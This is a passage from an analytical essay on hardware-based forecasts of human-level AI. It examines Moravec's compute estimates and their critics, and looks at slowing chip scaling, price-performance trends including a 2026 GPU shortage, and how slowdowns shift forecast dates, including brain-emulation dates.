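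Even if one of the open dates turns out right, the reasoning behind it allowed for far less total computing than developers have used to train present systems. A machine that ran at $10^{14}$ operations per second and learned for twenty years, as a child does, would perform about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train in 2022 and Grok 4, released in 2025, about $5 \times 10^{26}$. The Grok 4 estimate is about 8,000 times the machine's twenty-year total.

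Moravec anticipated part of this. He expected big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, to do the learning once, and the makers to then copy the result into every robot. A factory machine of that size, running for a year, would perform about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. That is much closer than the childhood figure to the estimate for Grok 4, but still about 160 times below it. Moravec gave dates for the robot's computer but no separate date for the factory's.

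### Why AI stalled for thirty years

Computers improved enormously between 1960 and the late 1990s, but AI did not. This was an obvious problem for Moravec's view that better hardware leads to better AI.

He answered that AI researchers never got the better hardware. General computing power grew about 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, he wrote in 1998, while the power available to an individual AI program stayed near one MIPS. Budgets per machine fell about as fast as prices. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the sequence, and his paper of that year adds the machines:

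| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1960 | IBM 704 and other supercomputers of the day | about $10 million |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $1 million |
| Early 1980s | VAX minicomputer | $100,000 |
| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 |

All of these machines provided about one MIPS or slightly less. Military funding had paid for supercomputers after Sputnik, but it then declined while the number of research groups grew, so as prices fell, the groups bought more computers instead of more powerful ones. By around 1990, there were no cheaper machines left to buy. From then on, the power of a typical AI machine doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS in 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars on highways.

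He used chess as his comparison group. Because the game brought publicity, computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the period. Chess programs improved steadily from beginner level in the 1950s to world champion in 1997, when they searched about ten million times as many move sequences as they had at the start.

Hanson was not convinced, and in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the exchange about median and maximum machines mentioned earlier, he also raised a selection effect. He argued that progress in chess, vision and speech tracked hardware, but that many AI researchers had avoided those fields precisely because they seemed limited by computing power. These researchers had chosen problems that seemed limited by knowledge, meaning how many facts a program contained, and he saw no particular reason for faster machines to help with those. Moravec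 replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both huge computing power and huge amounts of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether the link to hardware might fail for the knowledge part. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, such as a sudden gift of $10^{14}$ operations per second to a few researchers, but maintained that computing power determined the rate of progress for the time being.

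He was also asked why nobody had used the parallel supercomputers that some AI laboratories owned in the 1980s and early 1990s. He replied that his robot-mapping program never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work out of a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, compared with 20 MIPS on his desktop workstation, because the processors spent so long passing data to each other.

Moravec sketched a model to show how little a redistribution of money would have changed. A thousand researchers each earn $100,000 and have a 100-MIPS computer that costs another $100,000. Human-level AI needs $10^8$ MIPS, and computing per dollar doubles every year, so their computers reach that level in year 20. If the funders fire all but ten researchers and spend the savings on supercomputers, the hardware is ready in year 14. Concentrating the money about a hundredfold therefore makes the hardware available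 six years sooner, but the remaining ten researchers would have to make all the discoveries that the thousand would have made, and in less time. Hanson pointed out that the model lacked the crucial part, a formula for how discoveries depend on both people and machines.

The 100,000-fold figure overstates how much computing power AI researchers went without, because it measures what a dollar bought. By Moravec's own numbers, the largest machines went from "a good fraction of a MIPS" in the late 1950s to about 1,000 MIPS in 1990, so a researcher with permanent access to the best computer would have gained a factor of a few thousand, which is still a lot to miss. Later events also support his account to some extent, since the neural networks that took over the field after 2012 used a training method researchers already had in the 1980s, on far faster machines. But the networks also changed,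 and a single history isn't enough to separate the effects of the two.

If he was right about the stall, cheaper chips help AI only when its researchers spend the savings on more computing power. A forecast based on price-performance has to assume that they will do so.

### A trick that never works?

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) sharply attacks this family of forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, presents his argument as a series of imaginary conversations, and in the subtitle he calls forecasting from biology "the trick that never works". In one conversation, a fictional Hans Moravec predicts strong AI in about 2010, when he expects supercomputers to reach $10^{13}$ operations per second.

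Yudkowsky mainly argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a given state of knowledge requires. Only the first has a trend that anyone can plot. The requirement falls as knowledge improves, so the amount of computing the brain uses is just one data point, produced by evolution with very different methods. He draws an analogy with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers obviously use energy differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that forecasting from computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about it.

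Several commenters objected that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. When one pointed out that Moravec's 1998 paper did not expect cheap brain-scale hardware until the 2020s, Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have updated a bad argument from 1988 after seeing ten years pass. Another commenter quoted the likely source of the 2010 date, a sentence in *Mind Children* that gives 2010 for a $10 million machine with the power "required for a humanlike computer" and 2030 for a $1,000 one. Another cited a page of the book whose heading puts human equivalence forty years away, which means 2028.

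The readers have the stronger argument. In 1998, Moravec also gave the 1988 forecast as forty years in his preface, and explained in his paper why nobody would use a supercomputer to imitate one person. Yudkowsky's footnote on the hardware is also wrong to say that Moravec's $10^{13}$ arrived in 2008, since the fastest machine had reached $10^{15}$ by then. If anything, the correct date helps Yudkowsky's case, because the largest computers have now exceeded Moravec's estimate for more than twenty years without becoming minds.

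One commenter replied more generally that anyone who calls a method a failure should compare it with another. He thought that forecasts resembling these had "fared relatively well compared to the alternatives", and asked for evidence to the contrary. He listed no alternatives, but some are easy to find. *Rise of the Robots* says that experts in the 1950s expected household robots within a decade or two. At the other extreme, Moravec reported in 1998 that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at his dates and found a few centuries more believable. The 1950s experts were clearly wrong, and although the researchers who expected centuries have not been refuted, a forecast of 2030 or 2040 looks a good deal better today than one of 2300.

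Shulman defended the emphasis on hardware in another comment, arguing that computing has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of AI researchers by only a few, so computing is the input that has changed most and deserves the most attention in a forecast. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy replied that a constant number of researchers still produces a growing stock of algorithms. Chess shows how hard it is to divide the credit between hardware and algorithms. One commenter estimated that modern algorithms would have let a team win the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computing, while modern hardware would have made the win more than 1,000 times cheaper. But no practical amount of hardware would bring the old programs up to the performance of 2015, so the algorithms look decisive when that is the goal.

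### What so few cases can show

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a much larger set, 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some dating back to the 1950s. More than a third put it 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts, and forecasts current in 2012 looked much like the ones that had already failed. These findings are close to what Platt had complained of, and they suggest that many forecasters choose a comfortably distant date first and then find reasons for it.

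Moravec's forecasts of ten, twenty, forty and forty years don't fit that pattern very well, and he could show how he got each of them. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished work that needs only steady effort from work that needs a new insight, and thought the first much easier to predict. The hardware dates depend mostly on steady effort, which may be why several of them were off by only a few years, whereas the AI dates also require new insight.

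Their study cannot show whether hardware-based forecasts of AI are more accurate than others, because hardly any besides Moravec's two early ones have reached their predicted dates. Yudkowsky cites another failed forecast, one he made as a teenager in 1999, that a self-improving AI would most realistically take off in 2020. Three failures are a small sample, and they come from people who later moved their dates back.

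A success would be just as hard to interpret, because the forecasts are not independent. Vinge relied on Moravec's estimate, and Kurzweil knew and cited Moravec's work. If human-level AI arrives in about 2029, Moravec's *Mind Children*, Vinge and Kurzweil will all appear to have been right, but that would be closer to one success than to three.

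## What has slowed in computer hardware and what has not

Forecasters in the 1990s could treat hardware progress as a single trend because smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper and used less power. These improvements no longer happen together. Clock speeds almost stopped rising around 2006, transistor density now grows more slowly, and transistors may no longer be getting cheaper. Moore's law has therefore slowed in the strict sense, which concerns transistors. But it had not slowed in the loose sense by the end of 2025, when the AI computing that a dollar buys was still growing fast.

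### Transistor density

Transistor density doubled about every two years in the two decades up to 2017, according to *Silicon-based Josephson junction field-effect transistors enabling cryogenic logic and quantum technologies* (2025), although the 14- and 10-nanometre generations took longer because they needed more complex processes and more printing steps. Density has grown more slowly in recent AI chips. Nvidia's specifications list 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres for its 2016 data-centre chip, the P100, and 80 billion on 814 square millimetres for the 2022 H100. Density therefore rose 3.9-fold in six years, doubling about every three years.

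The name of a chip generation no longer corresponds to any measurement on the chip. In "3-nanometre" chips, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite an industry roadmap in which this spacing shrinks only to 38 nanometres by 2037. Even if everything on the chip shrank by the same ratio in both directions, transistor density would rise 1.6-fold, less than one doubling.

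Manufacturers hope to increase density by stacking transistors, in a design called the CFET. *CMOS 2.0* (2025) finds no proposal beyond the CFET that seems able to keep the trend going.

### Clock speed and heat

Shrinking a transistor used to make it faster without making the chip hotter. This rule, called Dennard scaling, dates from 1974. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor of $k$. The energy of one switch is proportional to $CV^2$, the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls by a factor of $k^3$. The smaller transistor can switch $k$ times as often, so its power falls by a factor of $k^2$. Since $k^2$ times as many fit into the same area, each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before.

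The rule broke down around 2006. As *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains, it left out leakage current and threshold voltage. A transistor needs a minimum voltage to turn on, and if engineers lower that threshold too far, current leaks even when it is off. Once the voltage stops falling, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of $k$. A chip that still ran $k$ times faster would give off $k^2$ times as much heat per square millimetre, or twice as much for each doubling of density.

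In 2004, Intel sold a desktop processor that ran at 3.8 billion cycles per second. Today's fastest desktop processors run at 5 to 6 billion, only about 50 percent faster after two decades, and the H100 runs at just 1.83 billion. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put more processing units on each chip. More units do little for a program whose steps must run in order, but a neural network consists mostly of multiplications that can run at the same time. AI therefore lost less from the end of Dennard scaling than most other software did.

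### The price of a transistor

Moore's original observation was partly about cost, since the number of transistors on a chip doubled without the chip becoming more expensive. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) claims that below 3 nanometres each further doubling costs more per transistor, but gives no measurements.

The prices of finished chips provide a rough check. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists release prices of $5,700 for the P100 in 2016 and $34,000 for the H100 in 2022, or about $370 and $425 per billion transistors. Inflation more than accounts for the increase, so the real price per transistor fell only slightly. Over the same period, the computation buyers got per dollar rose 17-fold. Both prices include memory and Nvidia's profit, so the cost of making a transistor may have fallen more than its price.

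### Where the extra computation came from

Nvidia's specifications allow a rough breakdown of the difference between the two chips:

| Change from the P100 to the H100 | Gain in peak operations per second |
|---|---|
| Denser transistors | 3.9 times |
| Larger chip | 1.3 times |
| Faster clock | 1.2 times |
| More operations per transistor in each cycle | 7 times |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 2 times |
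| All together | about 90 times |

The sevenfold gain comes mainly from specialised circuits called tensor cores, which the P100 lacked. A tensor core multiplies whole blocks of numbers in one step, so the chip uses far less circuitry to fetch and decode instructions for each multiplication. Engineers can make this change only once, and there is a limit to how much they can gain by refining it. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per cycle, and guess that at least a third of them are used for such operations. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 5,000 transistors. Removing all the overhead, which no working chip can do, would therefore gain roughly another factor of ten.

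The gains from using shorter numbers are also nearly exhausted. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, and developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI judges that they had made most of the easy gains by 2025. A 4-bit number can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1.

Chipmakers have also raised performance by making packages larger. The H100 die is already near the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, so Nvidia built its next generation, Blackwell, from two dies of about that size joined in one package. This helps because data moves faster within a package than between packages. But twice the silicon costs about twice as much, so larger packages improve a chip's performance more than its price-performance.

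Wider samples also show the contribution of design. In Epoch AI's hardware database, raw operations per second rose by about 20% a year, and tensor cores and shorter number formats provided further gains. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) includes tensor cores but holds the number format fixed at 16 bits, and finds growth of 36% a year.

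### Energy per operation and its limit

From 1946 to 2000, the number of operations a computer could perform per joule of energy doubled every 1.5 years. Since then it has doubled every 2.7 years, by estimates that Ho and colleagues cite. For leading AI chips, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. Epoch AI's newer overview gives both 40% annual growth and a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is inconsistent because 40% a year means doubling in about two years. The overview also reports that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. That implies a doubling time of 2.5 years, so the true figure is probably between two and 2.7 years.

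To find out how long this can go on, Ho and colleagues added up the least energy that a conventional chip could spend on one operation:

$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V^2.$$

The first term is the energy of a single transistor switch, $Q_S$, times the number of switches per operation, $N_T$. The second is the energy needed to charge the wires, which depends on their capacitance per unit length $C_L$, their average length $L$, their number $N$ and the voltage $V$. Some of these quantities are very uncertain. For example, the number of switches per operation could be anything from 30 to 3,000. Sampling from all the ranges gave a central estimate of $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ operations per joule with 4-bit numbers. The energy of a multiplication should grow with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ with 16-bit numbers, about 200 times what the H100 achieves.

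A factor of 200 is just under eight doublings, which at recent rates would take 15 to 21 years from the H100's release in 2022. One standard deviation in the estimate is a factor of five, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The gap is closer to 800-fold if chips are compared with the limit in 4-bit arithmetic, because the calculation assumes a 16-fold gain from going from 16 bits to 4, while real chips gain only about fourfold. The estimate also excludes reversible computing, in which circuits would recover the energy of each switch instead of turning it into heat, but nobody has made that work at a useful scale.

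Because electricity costs money, an energy limit is also a limit on price-performance. Ho and colleagues assumed a 2023 price of $30,000 for an H100 and calculated that it would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips became free and nothing else changed, a dollar would buy 11 times as much computing. If chips also became 200 times more energy-efficient, a dollar would buy about 2,200 times as much, or about 11 doublings, after which computing would get cheaper only if electricity did.

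### Price-performance up to 2025

Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the combined peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. It multiplies operations by the bit length of the numbers they use, so doubling a chip's speed by halving that length does not raise its measured performance. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per inflation-adjusted dollar grew by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years).

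The growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024. Then buyers switched to Blackwell chips, and price-performance roughly doubled within a year. Three years of data covering essentially one change of generation can't establish a new trend. Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of about 2.5 years across all generations since the early 2010s. Both rates are slower than the 12 to 18 months that Moravec and Bostrom used, but neither shows a recent slowdown.

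Chip prices also include a good deal of profit. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, Nvidia's newest chip in the data. This overstates Google's advantage, because Google's figure is based on what it pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's is based on the price to customers. More competition could therefore make AI computing cheaper without any technical progress, though again only once.

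### The shortage of 2026

Epoch AI's series uses purchase prices and stops at the end of 2025, just before the market changed. Its dashboard still showed growth of 49% a year in November 2026, but that figure came from the same data.

Rental prices are more current, and an old chip allows a clean comparison because its performance doesn't change. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a dollar bought 28% less computing than it had five months earlier. Most of the industry had expected the arrival of Blackwell to make older chips cheaper. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has a stake in the market because it helps to arrange such rentals and sells its price data, but it surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers and checks their answers against actual transactions.

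Other price data show the same trend, with some exceptions. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the posted prices of 75 providers. The median for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. This overstates the increase for any one chip, because expensive models such as Nvidia's B300 joined the group during that period. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

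The shortage extends to memory, which every AI chip needs in large amounts. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types were on track to reach four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators delayed or abandoned new installations, which made rentals even scarcer. The most expensive component of an AI chip is a fast, stacked memory that only three companies produce in large quantities. In December 2025, an executive at one of them, Micron, said the gap between supply and demand was the largest he had seen in 25 years.

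More price increases may follow. Akash Network, which runs a marketplace for rented computing, cites a press report that Nvidia systems shipped from early 2027 will cost about 17% more. It also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a rack of Nvidia's new Rubin chips costs $7.8 million, compared with $4 million for the current rack, partly because its memory costs over five times as much. These figures are second-hand. Even if they are right, price-performance still improves if the new rack does more than twice the work. *Photons = Tokens* cites Nvidia's claim that throughput when running trained models rises roughly fivefold per generation, and half of that would be enough.

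Electric power limits how many chips companies can run more than it limits what each operation costs. According to Epoch AI, energy efficiency and price-performance have improved at about the same rate, so each dollar spent on chips still adds about as many watts as before, and demand for power grows with spending. Developers have so far found enough power, at least for their largest projects. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But SemiAnalysis reports that prices for gas turbines and data-centre space have jumped.

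Price-performance, then, reversed in 2026 for anyone renting a given chip, but the data do not yet show whether it did for buyers of new chips. It reversed because demand exceeded what factories could supply, while the chips themselves kept improving. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a November 2026 page of its latest findings, puts the growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity. The first measure takes memory and the links between chips into account, so newer hardware has improved by more than its arithmetic speed suggests.

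### Memory that has stopped getting cheaper

New factories can end the shortage, but memory also has a technical problem that began long before it. *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cost per byte of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, has been flat for over a decade. A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge in a tall, narrow capacitor. Manufacturers can still make the cell smaller, but etching the capacitor has become so difficult that the smaller cell costs no less. SRAM, the faster memory built into processors, has a different problem. Each cell relies on two matched halves, and at nearly atomic dimensions, manufacturing variations make the halves differ. Arithmetic circuits tolerate such variations better because every stage restores the signal.

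Better packaging has made up for some of this. Reading a bit from memory on a separate circuit board takes about 10,000 femtojoules (a femtojoule is $10^{-15}$ joules). Stacked memory inside the chip's package takes about 2,000 and delivers 12 times as much data per second. *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) predicts that these stacks will stop getting denser beyond 20 layers, and notes that packaging does not remove the memory cells' underlying limits. As arithmetic gets cheaper and memory does not, memory makes up a growing share of a system's cost, which slows the decline in total cost.

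Moravec's forecast for the 2020s has not come true by his own full specification, which required memory as well as speed to match the brain. His guess of one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections gave 100 million megabytes. He expected memory to keep pace with speed because the ratio between them had stayed constant throughout the history of computing. The $999 graphics card that reached his speed in 2025 has 16,000 megabytes of memory, about 6,000 times too little. Closing that gap would take more than 12 doublings, and the price of memory per byte had been flat for a decade.

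### What each doubling costs

Even the doublings that arrived on time took more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of chip density with the research effort behind it, which they estimated by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Density grew at a steady rate from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end this took 18 times as much effort as at the start, a doubling about every ten years. If the industry's research budget stopped growing, the doublings in density would come further and further apart.

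Chip factories have also become more expensive. Moravec reported that the cost of a new plant was approaching a "prohibitive" billion dollars in 1996. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) puts a leading-edge plant at $15–20 billion. Moravec wasn't worried by the cost, because cheaper plants could make the same chips in smaller quantities, and he took the high cost as a sign that large companies were competing to lower prices. That reading is harder to defend now that a single company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips. But demand for AI also pays for factories that no earlier market could have supported.

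### Earlier false alarms

Moravec described two earlier occasions when people announced the end of chip progress. In the mid-1970s, the finest details on a chip were approaching three micrometres, barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them. Experienced engineers warned that random impurities would ruin most components, that crowded wires would interfere with one another, and that chips would become too hot to cool. The remedies, such as light of shorter wavelength, had existed in laboratories for years. Manufacturers adopted them when they had to, and progress sped up. A second wave of articles appeared in 1996, with predictions that progress in electronics would last perhaps another decade. The worries included electrons tunnelling out of tiny transistors and, again, wiring and heat.

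The 1996 warning was more accurate than Moravec acknowledged, because heat did end Dennard scaling about a decade later. Transistor density kept growing, though, so people who remember only that Moore's law survived tend to think the warning was entirely wrong.

On both occasions, engineers predicted trouble while the curves were still rising on schedule. Moravec could point to a graph of computing per dollar that showed no sign of levelling off. The present concern is based on slowdowns that have already happened in clock speed, density and the decline in memory prices. Of the main trends, only price-performance still looks like his graph.

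He also argued that successors to the ordinary transistor already existed in laboratories, and mentioned single-electron transistors, quantum dots and single-molecule switches. Nearly thirty years later, none of them has replaced it. Today's leading candidates are carbon nanotubes and sheets of material a few atoms thick. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* argues that nanotubes meet all the main requirements for a successor, but *CMOS 2.0* considers both unproven.

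Processors made from atomically thin materials are certainly at an early stage. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026) reports that they had 115 transistors in 2017 and now have about as many as the first commercial silicon processors, such as the Intel 4004 of 1971. The 4004 had about 2,300. Reaching the H100's 80 billion from there takes 25 doublings, or fifty years at the traditional pace. Conventional silicon transistors will reach basic electrical limits between 2026 and 2028, according to the industry roadmap. A new material could progress much faster than silicon did by using the designs and machinery developed for silicon, but it would have to progress very fast to be ready by then.

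Growth in price-performance seems more likely than not to slow during the 2030s. The best reason to suspect another false alarm is that computing on AI chips kept getting cheaper after growth in transistor density slowed, through changes that a transistor count misses, such as specialised circuits and shorter number formats. But these have already delivered most of their possible gains, whereas the remedies of the 1970s allowed decades of further shrinking. A complete stop that soon seems unlikely, because the energy estimate leaves room for roughly five to ten more doublings of efficiency beyond the H100.

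## How a slowdown or an uncertain growth rate changes the date

The date formula, $t = D\log_2(R/C)$, uses one doubling time for the whole wait. If the doubling time changes along the way, the forecaster has to count the doublings as they happen. Let $D(s)$ be the doubling time $s$ years from now. In a short interval $ds$, computing completes a fraction $ds/D(s)$ of a doubling, so it reaches the requirement in the year $t$ for which

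$$\int_0^t \frac{ds}{D(s)} = \log_2\frac{R}{C}.$$

The left-hand side is the number of doublings completed by year $t$, and the right-hand side is the number needed, as before. When $D$ is constant, the left-hand side equals $t/D$, which gives the earlier formula.

### One requirement, four kinds of growth

Suppose human-level AI needs a million times as much computing as a forecaster can buy today, which is 19.9 doublings. If computing keeps doubling every 18 months, the wait is 19.9 × 1.5, or about 30 years.

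Now suppose computing doubles every 18 months for ten years and every three years after that. In the first decade it doubles 6.7 times and grows 102-fold. The other 13.3 doublings take three years each, or about 40 years, which makes about 50 years in all. More generally, if computing needs $n$ doublings and the doubling time changes from $D_1$ to $D_2$ after $s$ years, the wait is

$$t = s + \left(n - \frac{s}{D_1}\right)D_2.$$

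With the numbers above, this comes to about $60 - s$ years, so each extra year of fast growth brings the date one year closer. An immediate slowdown of this size only doubles the wait. Epoch AI's 2.5-year doubling time for AI chips since the early 2010s would also give about 50 years if it held throughout.

Growth could also stop being exponential. Suppose that after the first decade computing grows by the same amount each year. If it keeps the rate it had at the end of that decade, which is $102 \times \ln 2 / 1.5$, or about 47 times today's amount per year, the remaining 999,898 takes about 21,000 years. If each later year adds only as much as the tenth year did, 38 times today's amount, it takes nearly 27,000 years.

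Finally, computing might keep doubling every 18 months for 20 years, until it reaches ten thousand times today's level, and then stop growing. The hardware then never reaches the requirement, so the equation has no solution.

The table adds the waits for requirements a thousand times lower and a thousand times higher:

| Growth of computing | Thousandfold requirement | Millionfold requirement | Billionfold requirement |
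|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 18 months | 15 years | 30 years | 45 years |
| Doubles every 3 years after the first decade | 20 years | 50 years | 80 years |
| Linear after the first decade | 29 years | 21,000 years | 21 million years |
| Stops at ten thousand times today's level | 15 years | never | never |

A slowdown makes an error in the estimated hardware requirement shift the date further, because the extra doublings come at the end of the wait, when each one takes longest. A forecaster who puts the requirement at a million when it is actually a billion has missed ten doublings. Those add 15 years at 18 months each, 30 years at three years each, and about 50 years at five years each. Under linear growth, the wait depends on the requirement itself rather than its logarithm, so a requirement a thousand times higher makes the wait about a thousand times longer. Under the ceiling, an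 error in the requirement can determine whether the forecast gives a date at all.

### Gradual slowdowns

An abrupt change is easy to calculate but probably unrealistic. Suppose instead that the doubling time starts at $D_0$ and lengthens by $a$ years every year, so that $D(s) = D_0 + as$. Solving the equation for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{D_0}{a}\left(e^{an} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the doubling time starts at 18 months and lengthens by 0.05 years, or 18 days, every year. After a decade it is still only two years, and a forecaster could easily mistake the change for a few bad chip generations. But the required millionfold increase takes 51 years, about as long as with the abrupt slowdown. If the doubling time lengthens by 0.1 years every year, the increase takes 95 years. If it lengthens by 0.69 years every year, growth is linear.

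Computing might also approach its ceiling along an S-curve, on which growth looks exponential at first and then slows as the ceiling gets closer. On the standard version of this curve (the logistic curve), with a ceiling $M$ far above today's level, the wait is approximately

$$t = D\left[\log_2\frac{R}{C} - \log_2\left(1 - \frac{R}{M}\right)\right],$$

where $D$ is the doubling time at the start. The second term is the delay that the ceiling causes. It is negligible for a requirement far below the ceiling. For a requirement at half the ceiling it adds one doubling, at 90% it adds 3.3, and at 99% it adds 6.6. With a ceiling of ten thousand times today's level and an initial doubling time of 18 months, a requirement of 5,000 takes 20 years and one of 9,900 takes 30. A requirement of 10,000 takes forever. Near the ceiling, a one percent mistake in the brain estimate can therefore matter more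 than a thousandfold mistake does on an exponential.

### How far ahead to trust the trend

The oldest way to allow for a slowdown is to stop extrapolating at a certain year. In 1997, Bostrom gave Moore's law about fifteen years of predictive power and explained why the growth had to end at some point. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of space with a given amount of energy can hold. A civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would gain volume only in proportion to the cube of time, so in the very long run its computing could grow no faster than $t^3$ unless physicists discovered something new. On a cubic curve, if the computing required is a thousand times more than estimated, the wait is about ten times as long.

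He expected the law to lose its credibility long before such limits mattered. His figure of fifteen years was a judgement rather than an estimate derived from data. He based it partly on the law's past success and partly on techniques chipmakers were already developing, such as printing with shorter-wavelength light and stacking circuits in layers. He also noted that the industry spent $20–30 billion a year on research and that progress could slow when this funding levelled off. For later years he recommended studying what is physically feasible, but he warned that such a study can show at best what people could build if they wanted to, not when they would build it. It may therefore give the formula a ceiling, but it can't give a doubling time.

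Fifteen years turned out to be too cautious for the largest machines. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ran at $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second in June 2018. That is 16.3 doublings above the machine Bostrom started from, or one every 15 months on average, which is within his range of 12 to 18 months. But the largest machines can also grow because governments spend more on them, so Summit is weaker evidence about how much computing a dollar buys.

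A blog post, *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017), uses a similar limit but also a range of growth rates. It uses estimates of the brain's computing power from $10^{16}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP/s, which would have cost between $1,000 and $1 billion an hour in 2015. It assumes that organisations would start paying for human-level AI at somewhere between $100,000 and $1 million an hour. In the worst case, the price has to fall from $1 billion to $100,000 an hour, which is four tenfold falls. Recent trends implied 4 to 12 years for each tenfold fall, and the slow end looked more realistic. At 12 years each, the hardware becomes affordable in 2063, which the post gives as a rough upper bound. At 4 years each, the date would be 2031, so the growth rate alone accounts for a difference of 32 years.

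The post's author was reluctant to forecast prices much beyond 2030 and had almost no confidence that they would still be falling in 2063. That makes 2063 a poor upper bound. A slow but steady trend would reach the requirement in that year, but if the trend stopped in the 2040s, the requirement would be met later or never.

### Two growth rates for brain emulation

The effect of the rate is easiest to see in forecasts of whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology in which engineers scan a brain in detail and run a software copy of it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated when a million dollars would buy enough computing for this, assuming that Moore's law continued unchanged. They used two trends. Supercomputers gave ten times as much computing per dollar every 3.7 years, and ordinary computers every 6.4 years, which correspond to doubling times of 13 and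 23 months. The answer also depends on how much detail the copy needs:

| What the software has to simulate | FLOP/s | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary-computer trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | $10^{15}$ | 2008 | 2023 | 15 years |
| Individual neurons that send signals | $10^{18}$ | 2019 | 2042 | 23 years |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | $10^{22}$ | 2033 | 2068 | 35 years |
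| Proteins | $10^{26}$ | 2048 | 2093 | 45 years |
| Single molecules | $10^{43}$ | 2111 | 2201 | 90 years |

The two trends start from different prices, which accounts for the 15-year difference in the top row. Each further factor of ten in the requirement adds 2.7 years to the difference. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that exact requirements were unnecessary because a factor of ten adds only about five years. Five years is about the average of the two trends' figures, 3.7 and 6.4 years, but the requirements in their table span 28 factors of ten.

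*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concludes that full emulation should be possible before mid-century if simulating the electrical activity within neurons is enough. This holds on the supercomputer trend, which gives a date of 2033. On the ordinary-computer trend, the date is 2068 if the computer costs a million dollars and 2049 if it costs a billion, so only the larger budget meets the mid-century date.

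By 2025, hardware performance was between the two trends or close to the slower one, depending on the number format. A thousand of the $999 graphics cards described earlier perform $1.1 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. The supercomputer trend reaches $10^{17}$ in about 2015 and the slower ordinary-computer trend in about 2036, so the cards were roughly ten years behind the first and ten years ahead of the second. With 64-bit numbers, the same cards perform $9 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, close to what the slower trend gives for 2023. Nobody yet knows how much precision an emulation would need.

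### Drawing the inputs at random

Two trends give two dates but no probabilities. To get probabilities, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, ran 100,000 imaginary futures on a computer. The name refers to the method, which is to draw the uncertain inputs at random many times and count the results. Each run had these steps:

1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs, centred on the electrical activity within neurons, and convert it into a computing requirement.
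2. Draw a budget between a million and a billion dollars, with each factor of ten equally likely.
3. Draw a new set of data points from historical figures for computing per dollar. Some points appear several times and others not at all. Fit an S-curve to the result.
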